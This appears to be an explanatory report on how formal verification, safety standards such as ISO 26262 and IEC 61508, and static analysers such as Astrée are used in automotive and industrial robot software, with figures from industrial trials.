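# Which formal verification practices survive in automotive engineering and industrial robotics, and what that predicts for AI laboratories

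## Formal verification and the making of car and robot software

Formal verification uses mathematical analysis to show that software, a chip or a control rule meets a precisely stated property in every case a model covers. Computer scientists have worked on it since at least the 1960s, when Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare published techniques for proving programs correct. It has a place in aviation's mandatory certification procedure, as Huisman, Gurov and Malkis (2020) report in *Formal Methods*, and several metro lines run on control software developed with it.

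Software in cars and industrial robots can injure people too, but manufacturers build these products for a mass market, in many variants, and keep changing them. Whether a formal verification technique stays in use after its first trial under those conditions has some bearing on AI laboratories, which must also decide how much rigorous assurance to build into their work.

### What a proof adds to a test

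A small function in a car's control software might read two sensor values, a and b, each a 16-bit whole number between 0 and 65,535, and divide some quantity by a − b + 12, where the 12 corrects a fixed offset between the sensors. The division fails when b is 12 more than a, which happens for 65,524 of the roughly 4.3 billion possible input pairs, or about one in 65,500. A tester who tries the obvious values (both zero, both at the maximum, one of each) sees nothing wrong. A thousand random tests have about a 1.5% chance of hitting the fault.

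At a million tests a second, a computer could test all the pairs in a little over an hour. With a third 16-bit input, it would take almost nine years. Real control software also stores values from one step to the next, so the result depends on what happened earlier.

If the sensors' data sheet guarantees that b never exceeds a, then a − b is at least 0, the divisor is at least 12, and the division cannot fail. This argument covers every permitted pair, and it gets no longer when the inputs get wider. *Formal Methods in Industry* (ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction, noting that testing and simulation can prove that a faulty run exists but cannot show that none does, because they never explore all of a system's behaviour.

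A specification states precisely what a system must do or must never do. In this example, it is the rule that the divisor is never zero. Without the guarantee from the data sheet, the rule does not hold, and a verification tool can return a counterexample, a concrete run that breaks the rule, such as a = 100 and b = 112. Engineers value counterexamples because they can replay them and look for the cause.

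Many tools save effort by calculating with ranges instead of exact values. If a program divides by a − b + 12, and a and b each lie between 0 and 65,535, such a tool calculates that the divisor lies between −65,523 and 65,547. It warns of a possible division by zero because that range includes 0. If b never exceeds a, this is a false alarm, a warning about an error that cannot occur in any real run, and it arises because the calculation with ranges loses the relation between a and b. The tool can still be sound, which means that it never reports a system free of an error that the system can produce under the analysis's assumptions. Ter Beek and colleagues explain that an analysis raises false alarms when it includes some impossible behaviour along with all actual behaviour, and can miss real errors when it leaves out some actual behaviour.

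Tools that search through all the states a system can reach face another difficulty, which computer scientists call state explosion. A state is one complete set of values for everything the program stores. Each additional on/off flag doubles the number of possible states, so 40 flags allow about 1.1 trillion, and a single 16-bit counter multiplies that by 65,536. The states of a realistic system may not fit in a computer's memory, and ter Beek and colleagues add that many of these tools do not accept floating-point numbers (numbers with a fractional part, in the usual computer format). The engineer therefore has to build a smaller model, using judgement to leave out whatever does not matter to the property being checked.

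A correct proof can also mislead if its model doesn't match the physical system. For example, if one of the sensors ages and b drifts above a, the division can fail. Gleirscher, Foster and Woodcock discuss this "reality gap" in *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods* (2018). No model reproduces a physical system exactly, and adding detail makes a model harder to analyse. The gap is small for a program that only sorts a list, but larger for a brake or a robot arm, which is subject to friction and wear and has people nearby.

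### How carmakers produce control software

A car's software runs on electronic control units (ECUs), small computers that traditionally manage one function each, such as braking, lighting or climate control. The most advanced cars may need over 100 of them, according to *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* (Liotou, Tzelalidou and Christodoulou, 2026). The International Energy Agency's *Vehicle software and software-defined vehicles* (2026), part of its annual report on electric cars, describes a move to fewer ECUs under central computers, which manufacturers can update wirelessly after the sale. Many companies now merge some functions onto shared computers but keep dedicated controllers for safety-critical or legacy systems. Dedicated controllers suit formal verification fairly well because their programs are small compared with general software and follow stricter construction rules.

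Engineers draw much of this control software as diagrams before any code exists. The usual tool is Simulink, a commercial program from MathWorks in which blocks stand for calculations and lines carry signals between them. *Model-based Development for Autonomous Driving Software Considering Parallelization* (2025) calls it the de facto standard for this approach. The engineer simulates the diagram, corrects it, then has a code generator translate it into C, the programming language of most ECUs. A compiler turns the C into instructions for the ECU's processor.

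*Multiple Analyses, Requirements Once* (Berger, Nellen and colleagues, 2019) describes this process at Ford, which ran the project with RWTH Aachen University. A formal check can be applied to either the Simulink model or the C code generated from it. Engineers already know the model's diagram, but a proof about the model doesn't cover the code generator. Checking the C code includes whatever the generator produced, but the results then refer to code no human wrote. Either way, someone must first translate the requirements, which many people write in ordinary language, into the tool's input language, and nearly every tool has its own.

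The software also contains calibration parameters, which are numbers that stay constant while the program runs. Engineers adjust them beforehand, for instance to tune a controller or select a function. A proof for one setting does not carry over to another, so engineers must either cover the whole permitted range in one proof or repeat the proof for each new setting.

Few carmakers write all their own software. Suppliers deliver many ECUs with the software already installed, and *Software-Defined Vehicle Ecosystems in Transformation* (2026) describes the industry's starting point as "proprietary software and siloed supply chains". A carmaker that wants to prove something about two ECUs from different suppliers needs a usable model or source code from both. According to the IEA, Tesla, Toyota and BYD emphasise in-house development. Volkswagen, by contrast, gave up its ambition to develop its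 core vehicle software entirely through its own subsidiary in 2023 and turned to partnerships.

The Swedish truck and bus maker Scania develops an unusual amount in-house and is unusually open about how it works. *Formal Verification in Automotive Industry* (Nyberg, Gurov and colleagues, 2018) reports that about 1,000 of its roughly 4,000 research and development engineers work on the electrical system, mostly on embedded software. The company has a single product line, in which a mining truck and a city bus are two configurations. Some part of what goes into production, typically software, changes every week, and most of the code is legacy code that engineers modify in small steps. Just twenty independent yes/no options would give more than a million configurations, so a proof about one vehicle establishes little about the fleet unless the model includes the options. A change of only a few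 lines can also invalidate the previous week's proof.

Most of Scania's embedded engineers trained in mechanical engineering, electrical engineering or applied physics. Computer scientists are rare, and engineers learn programming largely from colleagues. One engineer may handle everything from requirements to testing for one part of the vehicle, with little emphasis on written documentation. This approach can work very well for building trucks, but formal verification can't start without a written specification.

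### How robot software differs

An industrial robot usually works in a cell with conveyors, clamps, sensors and a fence or light barrier. Different companies often write different layers of the cell's software.

The robot controller is the cabinet that drives the arm. Its manufacturer supplies the software that plans movements and regulates the motors, normally as a closed product. The customer, or an engineering firm that builds robot cells, adds a program in the manufacturer's own robot language, with instructions to move the arm, close the gripper or wait for a signal. The cell's programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer, coordinates the robot and the other machines. It reads its inputs, runs its program once, sets its outputs and starts again, typically many times a second. This fixed cycle gives an analyst a clear definition of a step, which much ordinary software lacks.

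Separate safety functions usually protect people. They stop the robot when someone opens the gate or presses the emergency button, and on newer robots they also limit speed, force or the space in which the arm may move. They run on redundant hardware, and the manufacturer has an outside body certify them. The builder of the cell sets parameters and connects signals but does not rewrite the certified part. As a result, the code that matters most for safety is small and stable, which suits it to rigorous analysis, and outsiders seldom see it.

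Research robots, and a growing number of commercial mobile ones, use the Robot Operating System (ROS). Despite its name, ROS is middleware, open-source software that lets separate programs exchange messages. A camera program can publish images under an agreed name, and any other program can subscribe to them. This lets developers combine parts from many sources, but the order and timing of messages vary from run to run, which adds to the states a verification tool has to consider. Car and robot software development overlap here, since an add-on lets engineers build programs for ROS and its successor, ROS 2, in Simulink.

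### Four outcomes and the evidence for each

A technique that somebody has tried in this setting can meet one of four fates.

| Outcome | Meaning | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Routine use | Engineers at several companies apply the technique to production software as a standing step of development | Company rules that require it, or accounts and surveys from several firms that cover successive releases |
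| Niche use | The technique is a standing step, but only in a few companies, teams or kinds of component | Repeated use on successive releases of an identifiable product |
| Pilot only | Someone tried the technique on industrial software, and no continued use is on record | A report of the trial, and a search for later use that finds none |
| Dropped | A company that used the technique, or had decided to, gave it up | A statement from the company or its engineers |

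The table omits sales figures because firms can buy software long before they deploy it. In *The Illusory Diffusion of Innovation* (1999), Fichman and Kemerer compared when firms acquired a software technology with when they deployed it, and called the difference an assimilation gap. The gap was significant for relational databases and very pronounced for computer-aided software engineering tools, which were used to design software and generate parts of it. Like verification tools, these required buyers to learn a new way of working before they could benefit. A vendor's customer list therefore shows who bought a licence, but may not show who uses the tool.

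Adoption also lacks a clear date. *Integrating New Tools into Information Work* describes it as a long process of negotiation and experiment in which researchers usually can't find a single point of decision. Some cases will inevitably fall on the border between pilot and niche use. *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods* offers a helpful test by reserving the term "practical use" for cases such as control software in a product that a company sells. Use within a research project still counts as research, even if the code came from industry.

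Tool maturity also matters. Huisman and colleagues place typical research prototypes at levels 3 to 5 of the nine-level technology readiness scale and say industrial use requires level 8 or above. A prototype may, for example, ignore how a program handles exceptional situations. A company that used such a tool in a pilot could not simply have kept using it afterwards, however good the results were.

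### What the published record leaves out

Most accounts of formal verification in industry come from people who develop or sell it. For example, ter Beek and colleagues, some of whom work for companies that use formal methods, selected the applications in their survey based on their own expertise and experience. They also set out to argue that universities should teach the subject. They disclose all of this. Their survey is good evidence that the successes happened, but it cannot show how common they are.

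Disappointing trials tend to go unpublished. Dieste and Juristo (2021), in *Publication Bias*, examine practices associated with this problem in software engineering experiments, where positive or statistically significant results are more likely to be published. Companies have even less reason than universities to announce that a tool did not work out. Scania is an exception. After six case studies over eight years, Nyberg and colleagues wrote that they had "so far failed to introduce formal techniques on a larger scale". Someone who had read only one of the successful trials would have expected wider use.

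In *Empirical Formal Methods*, ter Beek and Ferrari (2022) point out that authors often call something a "case study" when it is a demonstration on a single example or a set of lessons collected afterwards. Another weakness is that the researcher typically builds the model and runs the proof, while a contact at the company confirms that the model is faithful. The result shows what a specialist can achieve with the company's help, but not what the company's own engineers would achieve on a normal schedule, and it rarely includes a comparison with the testing they would otherwise have done. The learning curve and the reduction in bugs are also hard to measure over projects that last for years. The evidence for robots is thinner still. In 2018, *New Opportunities for Integrated Formal Methods* concluded that there were too few practical comparative studies to draw firm conclusions about effectiveness,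 particularly for robots and autonomous systems.

Some techniques with few recent papers are probably still used successfully in industry. Ter Beek and Ferrari note that companies are reluctant to disclose proprietary data. An engineering team that runs the same analysis every night also has nothing new to publish about it. A lack of recent papers could therefore mean either that a technique failed or that its use became routine.

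## What the safety standards ask for

ISO 26262 is the main international standard for functional safety in cars, meaning protection against hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. It adapts IEC 61508, an older standard for safety-related electronics in any industry. The current edition, the second, dates from 2018.

European law does not oblige carmakers to follow ISO 26262. ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical industry's association, points out that a car can get type approval without it. But German product liability law makes a manufacturer pay for damage unless it can prove that it worked to the state of the art, and most contracts with electronics suppliers require compliance with the standard. Only a judge could decide whether the standard was necessary in a given case, but ZVEI advises companies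 to assume that it is.

China is going further. *强标重构安全逻辑，车规芯片迎来溯源大考* (董, 2026) reports that three mandatory standards, for emergency braking, driver assistance and automated driving, make the review of functional-safety documents compulsory alongside track and road tests. A chip-safety specialist interviewed there explains that road tests cannot reproduce every fault inside a chip, so a car that passes them may still become unsafe when a chip fails. The documents are mostly safety manuals, failure analyses and lists of assumptions. Like a proof, they hold only under certain conditions. If a chip's manual assumes an external watchdog (a separate circuit that notices when the chip hangs) and the project uses an internal one, the chip maker's calculated figures no longer apply.

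### From a hazard to an ASIL

The amount of work ISO 26262 requires depends on the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A (least demanding) to D (most). Engineers rate three factors to assign an ASIL to a hazardous event, which is a malfunction combined with a driving situation. Ansys' *Efficient Development of Safe Automotive Software with ISO 26262 and ASPICE* (2022), a handbook from a company that sells development tools, reproduces the classes.

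| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
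| 4 | – | High probability | – |

The steering-column lock is an anti-theft bolt that blocks the steering wheel of a parked car. If it engaged at speed on a country road, people could die, so severity is S3. Exposure is E4 because most trips include driving at speed. Controllability is C3 because the driver could brake but not steer. The standard's grid assigns ASIL D to this combination, and ZVEI, which uses the same lock as an example, also applies ASIL D.

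If no factor is in class 0, the grid's answer depends only on the sum of the three digits. A sum of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Anything lower is "QM", for quality management, where ordinary good practice is enough. If the bolt engages while the driver is creeping into a parking space, a team might choose S1, E4 and C1, which add up to 6 and so give QM. Of the 36 combinations, one leads to D and three lead to C, although real hazards aren't spread evenly over the grid.

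Exposure measures how often the driving situation occurs, not how likely the malfunction is. The team must also ignore any safety measures inside the system it is rating. Even a flawless proof that the bolt cannot move while the car is moving would therefore leave the hazard at ASIL D. The proof could only serve as evidence that the developers had met the requirements for that level.

Engineers next turn the hazard into a safety goal, here that the lock must not engage while the car is moving, and break that goal down into requirements for hardware and software. In ZVEI's example, the analysis led to a new requirement that the software may set the vehicle speed to zero only after confirming that the value it received is valid. The two components that operate the lock must be simple, and their developers must build and test them to ASIL D.

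A company can apply the highest ASIL to all the software on a control unit, or separate the critical components from the rest. Separation keeps the ASIL D code small, which makes formal verification easier. But the company must then show that the other software cannot corrupt the critical part's memory, delay it or disturb its messages. ZVEI warns that older software often mixes safety-related and other functions so tightly that separating them means redesigning the architecture.

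### What "recommended" means

ISO 26262 lists methods in tables and rates each one for each ASIL. Two plus signs mean "highly recommended", one means "recommended", and "o" means no recommendation for or against. These are the ratings in the 2018 edition for the methods that matter most here, with testing for comparison.

| Method | Stage | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal verification | Architecture | o | o | + | + |
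| Control-flow and data-flow analysis | Architecture | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Formal verification | Software unit | o | o | + | + |
| Semi-formal verification | Software unit | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Static code analysis | Software unit | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Static analysis based on abstract interpretation | Software unit | + | + | + | + |
| Tests based on requirements | Software unit | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |

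A unit is a small piece of software that developers can test separately, and the architecture is how the software is divided into components and how they connect. The architecture table does not list semi-formal verification, static code analysis or abstract interpretation.

Semi-formal verification starts from a description in a notation that has fixed rules but no complete mathematical meaning. Simulink is one of the standard's examples, so the method with the stronger rating fits diagrams that car engineers already draw. Static code analysis examines a program without running it, and searching for patterns that match known faults is enough to qualify. The range calculation in the sensor example is a simple form of abstract interpretation, but the standard's footnote describes the method so broadly that an unsound tool could also qualify.

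Formal verification is thus recommended for ASIL C and D but never required. Ansys explains that methods in separately numbered rows apply together, while those in rows that share a number and differ by a letter (1a, 1b and so on) are alternatives. All the methods in both verification tables are alternatives, so a company chooses a combination and has to justify it to an assessor. ZVEI notes that no qualification scheme exists for assessors, and the industry judges them by experience and reputation.

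At ASIL D, ISO 26262 highly recommends ten of its fourteen methods for unit verification. They include inspection, several kinds of analysis, and tests that inject faults or compare the model's behaviour with the code's. Formal verification gets a weaker recommendation, as do abstract interpretation and pair programming. A separate table lists measures of how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. For ASIL D it highly recommends MC/DC, a demanding criterion that requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. A team that follows the strongest recommendations will have a large testing programme before it considers a proof.

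Suppliers of verification tools sometimes overstate these ratings or get other details of the standard wrong. AbsInt, which sells static analysers, correctly reports that formal verification of the architecture is recommended for ASIL C and D, but later groups formal verification with other static techniques and calls them all "(highly) recommended for all ASIL levels". It also uses the previous edition's table numbers, 6 and 9, for what are now Tables 4 and 7. Synopsys reproduces the 2018 ratings for unit verification correctly but describes static analysis as a "formal verification method". The ASIL grid in LDRA's *ISO 26262, functional safety, and ASILs* includes a controllability class, C4, that does not exist.

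### When a tool needs qualification

ISO 26262 requires engineers to consider what happens if a software tool they rely on in safety work is wrong. They first ask whether a faulty tool could introduce an error into the product or fail to detect one. If it could, they judge how confident they are that they would prevent or notice the fault. High confidence gives tool confidence level 1, medium confidence gives level 2, and anything lower gives level 3. Level 1 needs no further work. Levels 2 and 3 require tool qualification, which means producing evidence that the tool is reliable enough for its intended use.

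The level depends on how a team uses the tool. In ZVEI's example, a code generator is at level 3 if nobody checks its output. It drops to level 1 if reviews, static analysis and tests fully cover the generated code, or if a second generator produces code for comparison. A static analyser that looks for out-of-bounds array accesses is at level 3 when no other test targets that kind of error, since nobody would notice if it missed one.

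A team that wants a proof to replace tests usually has to qualify the prover. If the team keeps all its tests, it can argue that they would reveal any mistake by the prover, so the prover needs no qualification, but then the proof saves no testing. Counterexamples avoid this problem because an engineer can replay one and see whether the fault is real. A model checker, which searches a system's reachable states for violations, is therefore easy to introduce for finding bugs but much harder to introduce as a replacement for tests.

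The standard gives four ways to qualify a tool. For level 3 tools at ASIL A and B, it highly recommends arguing from previous use or evaluating how the tool was developed. At ASIL C and D, it more strongly recommends validating the tool, typically with a large test suite, or developing it under a safety standard. University prototypes have rarely been validated or developed in these ways. A vendor can qualify a tool once and sell it to many customers, whereas a carmaker that wants to use an unqualified tool would have to pay for the qualification alone. The user remains responsible even when the tool is certified, and Synopsys supplies a kit for testing whether its analyser works correctly in the customer's own environment.

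Ansys has qualified its code generator and its test environment, and tells customers who use both that they can skip the comparison of model and code. The same product family includes a model checker, which Ansys states "is not a qualified tool". Customers can use it to look for errors, but they have to qualify it themselves before its proofs can replace other evidence. NVIDIA's *Traceability to ISO 26262* does accept proofs in place of unit tests, using tools that their vendor has qualified for ASIL D.

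Changing a company's approved set of tools also takes effort. ZVEI notes that removing a redundant tool can invalidate the argument for the remaining ones. A new verifier has to be good enough to justify revisiting that argument, and a somewhat lower rate of false alarms may not be enough.

### The next edition

The third edition of ISO 26262 is still a draft. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018), which contains the method tables, passed a review in 2024 and remains current, although ISO has marked it for revision. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* (2026), which covers confidence in tools, went to a twelve-week ballot on 14 October 2026, so voting runs into early January. The guidelines in ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2026) went to ballot the same day.

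*What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), by the certification company UL, predicted that the third edition would be published in 2027. Its Chinese version, *ISO 26262第三版值得期待的新内容* (2024), expected changes to Part 6 for machine learning, including guidance on training data. The new edition could give formal verification a higher rating, but that would take years to affect most cars, because the draft of Part 8 exempts systems already in production or under development when the edition appears.

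### Hazards without a malfunction

ISO 26262 does not cover how well a system performs when everything works as designed. Suppose a car's emergency braking system mistakes an overhead sign for an obstacle and brakes hard on a motorway. The vehicle behind may crash into the car even though the radar is intact and the code matches its specification. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF.

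SOTIF sorts driving scenarios into four areas, by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers look for conditions that could trigger a hazard, such as low sun, a wet road or an unusual load on a lorry. To shrink the known hazardous area, they improve the system or restrict where it may operate, then test it in those scenarios. They also have to search for hazardous scenarios that nobody has thought of, using varied simulations, test drives and reports from cars already on the road. The aim is to make both hazardous areas small enough that the remaining risk is acceptable.

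A proof can help with the known scenarios. If the engineers can specify which objects the sensors will detect and how accurate the measured positions will be, they may be able to prove that the braking function responds correctly in all those cases. The overhead sign causes trouble because the sensor output is wrong, so the proof's assumption fails. Unknown scenarios are harder still, because nobody can model a scenario before thinking of it. The claim that no hazardous scenario remains undiscovered is about roads and people as well as code, so it cannot be derived from the code alone.

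Developers therefore base their safety argument on the range of scenarios they have tried and the rate at which new problems appear. This statistical argument needs a great deal of driving. Much of this driving happens in simulation, so someone has to justify the simulator as a model of reality. The gap between model and reality, which also limits proofs, is now a subject for standardisation in testing. Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published* reported in November 2026 on a new ISO standard for showing that virtual test results are trustworthy.

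ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI in road vehicles. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a document that ISO can issue faster than a full standard. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to derive the AI system's safety requirements from the vehicle's, and to manage training and test data as carefully as other safety-related material, from the first specification of a dataset to its maintenance. Developers must also analyse how the AI's errors could lead to harm and monitor the system after release. They combine the results in an assurance argument, a structured case, backed by evidence, that the AI system is acceptably safe for its intended use.

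A proof about a neural network could be part of the safety argument. But a proof needs a precise specification, and nobody has a precise rule for which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. ISO/PAS 8800 lets developers combine weaker kinds of evidence, including tests, data analysis and checks by conventional software around the network. This suits the technology, but it makes the outcome depend heavily on how critically an assessor reads the argument.

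### Robots and machines

ISO 10218, a safety standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. Its first part covers the robots themselves, and its second covers complete robot applications and cells. It sets out which safety functions a robot needs and how reliable they must be. For robots that share a space with people, it also includes rules on contact forces and on the distance a robot must keep. The 2025 edition states its functional-safety requirements more explicitly than the 2011 edition did.

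ISO 13849 explains how to design the control parts that carry out these functions. It uses performance levels from a to e, which engineers choose, as with an ASIL, by rating how serious an injury would be, how often people are exposed and whether they could avoid harm. Level d, a common requirement for robots, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. That limit applies to random hardware failures. Programming errors are present from the start, and ISO 13849 addresses them through rules for the development process, mainly careful specification, modular design, review and testing. Developers of embedded software for level e must follow IEC 61508.

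IEC 61508 has four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, and rates methods in tables similar to those of ISO 26262. The software part of its 2010 edition makes no recommendation at SIL 1 about formal methods for specifying requirements or formal proof for verifying software. It recommends both at SIL 2 and SIL 3, and highly recommends both at SIL 4.

| Standard | Scale | Rating of formal proof or verification |
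|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (cars) | ASIL A to D | Recommended at C and D |
| IEC 61508 (general) | SIL 1 to 4 | Recommended at SIL 2 and 3, highly recommended at SIL 4 |
| ISO 13849 (machine controls) | Level a to e | No rating of its own; refers to IEC 61508 for embedded software at level e |
| ISO 10218 (robots) | Uses the levels of the machinery standards | No rating |

IEC 61508 highly recommends proof only at SIL 4, which is meant for systems whose failure could kill many people at once, such as railway signalling. Robot manufacturers never reach that level, because the machinery standards stop at level e, which corresponds to SIL 3. ISO 26262 does not highly recommend proof even at ASIL D. Companies in both industries can therefore comply fully through thorough testing and other kinds of code analysis, which usually have more guidance and more qualified tools than proof does.

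In the EU, machines must also meet legal requirements before they go on sale. As of early December 2026, manufacturers still sell new robots under the Machinery Directive of 2006, which the Machinery Regulation of 2023 will replace on 20 January 2027. The regulation adds requirements to protect safety-related software against tampering. If a safety component relies on machine learning and has self-evolving behaviour, an independent body must assess it, and the manufacturer can no longer just declare that it conforms. The regulation does not prescribe a verification method.

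## Static analysis for run-time errors, memory and timing

A run-time error is a fault that occurs while a program runs, such as division by zero, access outside an array, or overflow, where a result is too large for the space reserved for it. In C, an error in one function can affect another. For example, a stray write in seat heater code may change a value that the brakes use if both run on the same ECU.

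The first Ariane 5 rocket failed in 1996 because its software could not fit a 64-bit number into a 16-bit integer. According to Todorov's doctoral thesis from the French carmaker PSA, *Automotive Embedded Software Design Using Formal Methods* (2020), that failure helped motivate the development of Polyspace, an analyser that MathWorks now sells. Its rival Astrée began at the École normale supérieure in Paris, and AbsInt turned it into a commercial product.

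### Calculating with ranges

Both tools use abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977. The range calculation in the sensor example is its simplest form. The analyser goes through the program instruction by instruction and keeps an interval (a lowest and a highest value) for each variable.

Suppose a function divides by speed + offset, where speed is a whole number from 0 to 250 and offset is a whole number from 1 to 10. The analyser adds the two lower bounds to get 1 and the two upper bounds to get 260. The divisor is always between 1 and 260, so it is never 0 and the division is safe for all 2,510 combinations.

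If the offset can instead range from 0 to 10, and an earlier line sets it to 1 whenever speed and offset are both 0, the division is still safe. But after that line, speed can still be anything from 0 to 250 and offset anything from 0 to 10, so the analyser computes a range of [0, 260] for the divisor. That range includes 0, so it raises a false alarm. As with the two sensors, the ranges lose the relation between the variables.

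A relational analysis also records facts about pairs of variables. Astrée's "octagon" domain stores limits on their sums and differences. After the earlier line, the sum of speed and offset is 1 if both were 0, and otherwise it was already at least 1. The analysis can therefore conclude that the divisor is at least 1, and it no longer raises the alarm. Tracking every pair takes a lot of computation, because 1,000 variables form almost 500,000 pairs, so analysers usually track relations only within small groups of variables.

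When the analyser misses a relation between variables, the user can make it analyse the program's branches separately for a while, which Todorov calls partitioning. In his example, a program sets X to 0 and Y to 1, or X to 1 and Y to 0, and then divides by X + Y. Astrée cannot prove the division safe until the user adds two directives, which make it check 1/(0 + 1) and 1/(1 + 0) as two cases.

Loops need another technique, called widening. Suppose a 16-bit counter i starts at 0 and a loop adds 1 to it while i is below 1,000. Following the loop round by round gives the ranges [0, 0], [0, 1], [0, 2] and so on for a thousand rounds, and the main loop of a control program never ends. When a bound keeps growing, the analyser therefore widens the range by raising the bound to the largest possible value, here 65,535. It then goes through the loop again. The condition limits i to [0, 999] inside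 the loop, adding 1 gives [1, 1000], and including the starting value gives [0, 1000]. If nothing in the loop limits the counter, the wide range remains and the analyser warns of an overflow. Todorov advises programmers to put the check directly before the operation it protects, where the analyser can make best use of it.

The analysis is sound because every step covers at least all the values that can occur. If it raises no alarms, the program has no errors of the covered kinds under the analysis's assumptions. AbsInt's *Fast and sound static analysis* reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology judged in 2020 that Astrée met its criteria for soundness.

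### Analysers, bug finders and rule checkers

People use the term "static analysis" for tools that offer very different guarantees.

| Kind of tool | Method | What a report without warnings shows | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound analyser | Covers every possible run with ranges and relations | No run-time error of the covered kinds can occur, under the analysis's assumptions | Astrée, Polyspace Code Prover |
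| Bug finder | Searches for common faults, using rules of thumb | The tool found nothing, but errors may remain | CodeSonar |
| Coding-rule checker | Compares the code with a set of rules | The code follows the rules that the tool checks | RuleChecker |

The best-known set of coding rules for cars is MISRA C. Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill (2018), who work for a company that sells checking tools, describe it in *The MISRA C Coding Standard and its Role in the Development* as a subset of the C language aimed initially at the automotive sector. It forbids functions that call themselves, for example, but a program can pass a routine rule check and still divide by zero.

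Autoliv, which makes airbags and seatbelts, uses the static analysis tool CodeSonar. AdaCore's *How Autoliv Transformed Its Embedded Code Quality with CodeSonar*, a vendor's case study, explains that engineers had been tracking MISRA compliance by hand and struggled to collect warnings in one place. CodeSonar helped with both and also detects memory faults. So a company can run static analysis every day without proving anything about its code.

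Users of a sound analyser can find real errors and still be unable to claim that none are left. Kastner (2010) reported that users had often fixed only the errors the tool reported as definite, because false alarms made it too slow to inspect the rest.

### Limits on memory and time

A processor keeps the local variables of each active function in a memory area called the stack. If too many function calls nest, the stack can overwrite other data. An analyser reads the compiled program, works out how much stack each function needs, and finds the chain of calls with the largest total. If the main function needs 64 bytes and calls a controller that needs 120, which then calls either a filter (48 bytes) or an error logger (200 bytes), the worst case is 64 + 120 + 200 = 384 bytes. The total must also allow for interrupts, which can occur while the chain is active. The MISRA ban on functions that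 call themselves makes the total easier to bound, since such functions can nest to any depth.

Worst-case execution time is the longest that a piece of code can take on a given processor. A crude upper limit is easy to find but often useless. Suppose a loop reads the same value 100 times, and each read takes 30 clock cycles from main memory or 2 from the cache, a small fast memory for recently used data. If the analyser must assume that every read goes to main memory, it gets 3,000 cycles. If it can prove that the value stays in the cache after the first read, it gets 30 + 99 × 2 = 228. Abstract interpretation proves this by computing which data must be in the cache at each point. The tool then looks for the slowest path through the code, and the engineer may have to specify how often certain loops can repeat. Todorov notes that a tighter limit can let a company choose a cheaper processor.

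Measuring a program's execution time in tests can miss the slowest path, and any instructions engineers add to measure it change the timing. Analysis of the compiled program avoids both problems. But execution time also depends on where the code is placed in memory, so AbsInt advises teams to repeat the analysis on the final program. Chips with several cores are harder to analyze because the cores compete for shared memory and can delay each other.

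*Finding all Potential Run-Time Errors and Data Races in Automotive Software* (Kästner, Miné and colleagues, 2017) describes stack and timing analysers as widely used in industry, but gives no figures for their use in the car industry. Several of the researchers work for the vendor AbsInt.

### What trials in cars measured

Kästner and colleagues, one of whom worked at Daimler, checked two early versions of control software for run-time errors by running Astrée without tuning it to remove false alarms. In *Formal Runtime Error Detection During Development in the Automotive Industry*, Hecking-Harbusch, Quante and Schlund (2023) report on a framework they built around Astrée at Bosch Research. The framework analyses the software one module at a time.

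| Software | Lines of C | Analysis time | Alarms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck brake controller (part) | 177,608 | 56 minutes | 776 places in the code | Kästner and colleagues |
| Fuel-tank controller (whole ECU) | 2,854,057 | 17 hours | 1,657 places in the code | Kästner and colleagues |
| Bosch control software | About 2 million | 12 hours | 28% fewer after the framework added context | Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues |
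| Bosch software library | About 1 million | Not given | 10 to 100 per module | Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues |

The first two line counts refer to preprocessed code, which includes the contents of every header file, so engineers wrote fewer lines than were counted. Even so, at ten minutes each, reviewing the 776 places with alarms in the brake controller would take about 129 hours, or more than three working weeks.

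Astrée also searched both programs for data races, which occur when two tasks access the same variable without coordination and at least one of them changes it. It found four in the brake controller, all genuine. The first analysis of the tank controller treated every task as able to interrupt any other and used simplified stand-ins for two standard components. It took a little over 5 hours and reported possible races on 1,044 variables. An analysis that accounted for the tasks' priorities and the order in which they start reduced the number to 215 but took more than 16 hours.

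When Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues ran Astrée on Bosch's braking subsystem as an integrated program, it raised 21 alarms but reached only 65% of the code. When they analysed each module separately, it reached 94% but raised 92 alarms, largely because it had to assume that functions could receive inputs that the rest of the program would never send. Their framework then inferred contracts, which state what a function may assume when called and what it must guarantee when it returns. For example, if one module divides by the result of a function in another module, and Astrée has already found that the function always returns at least 1, the contract removes the division-by-zero alarm. With these contracts, Astrée reached 99% of the code and raised 12 alarms.

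Working module by module also made larger programs manageable. For the two-million-line control software, whole-program analysis had taken more than three days at low precision, and the team had given up on a high-precision run after several weeks. Setting up Astrée properly for a new project could take up to a month, whereas the framework produced first results in a few days.

In the software library, about 10% of the alarms called for a change to the code. The researchers consider this remarkably high for industrial use, although about nine reviews in ten still led to no change. Some of the 10% concerned code that would not cause a fault in any current car. For example, Astrée warns about a function that reads a table without checking the index it receives, even if every existing caller passes a valid one.

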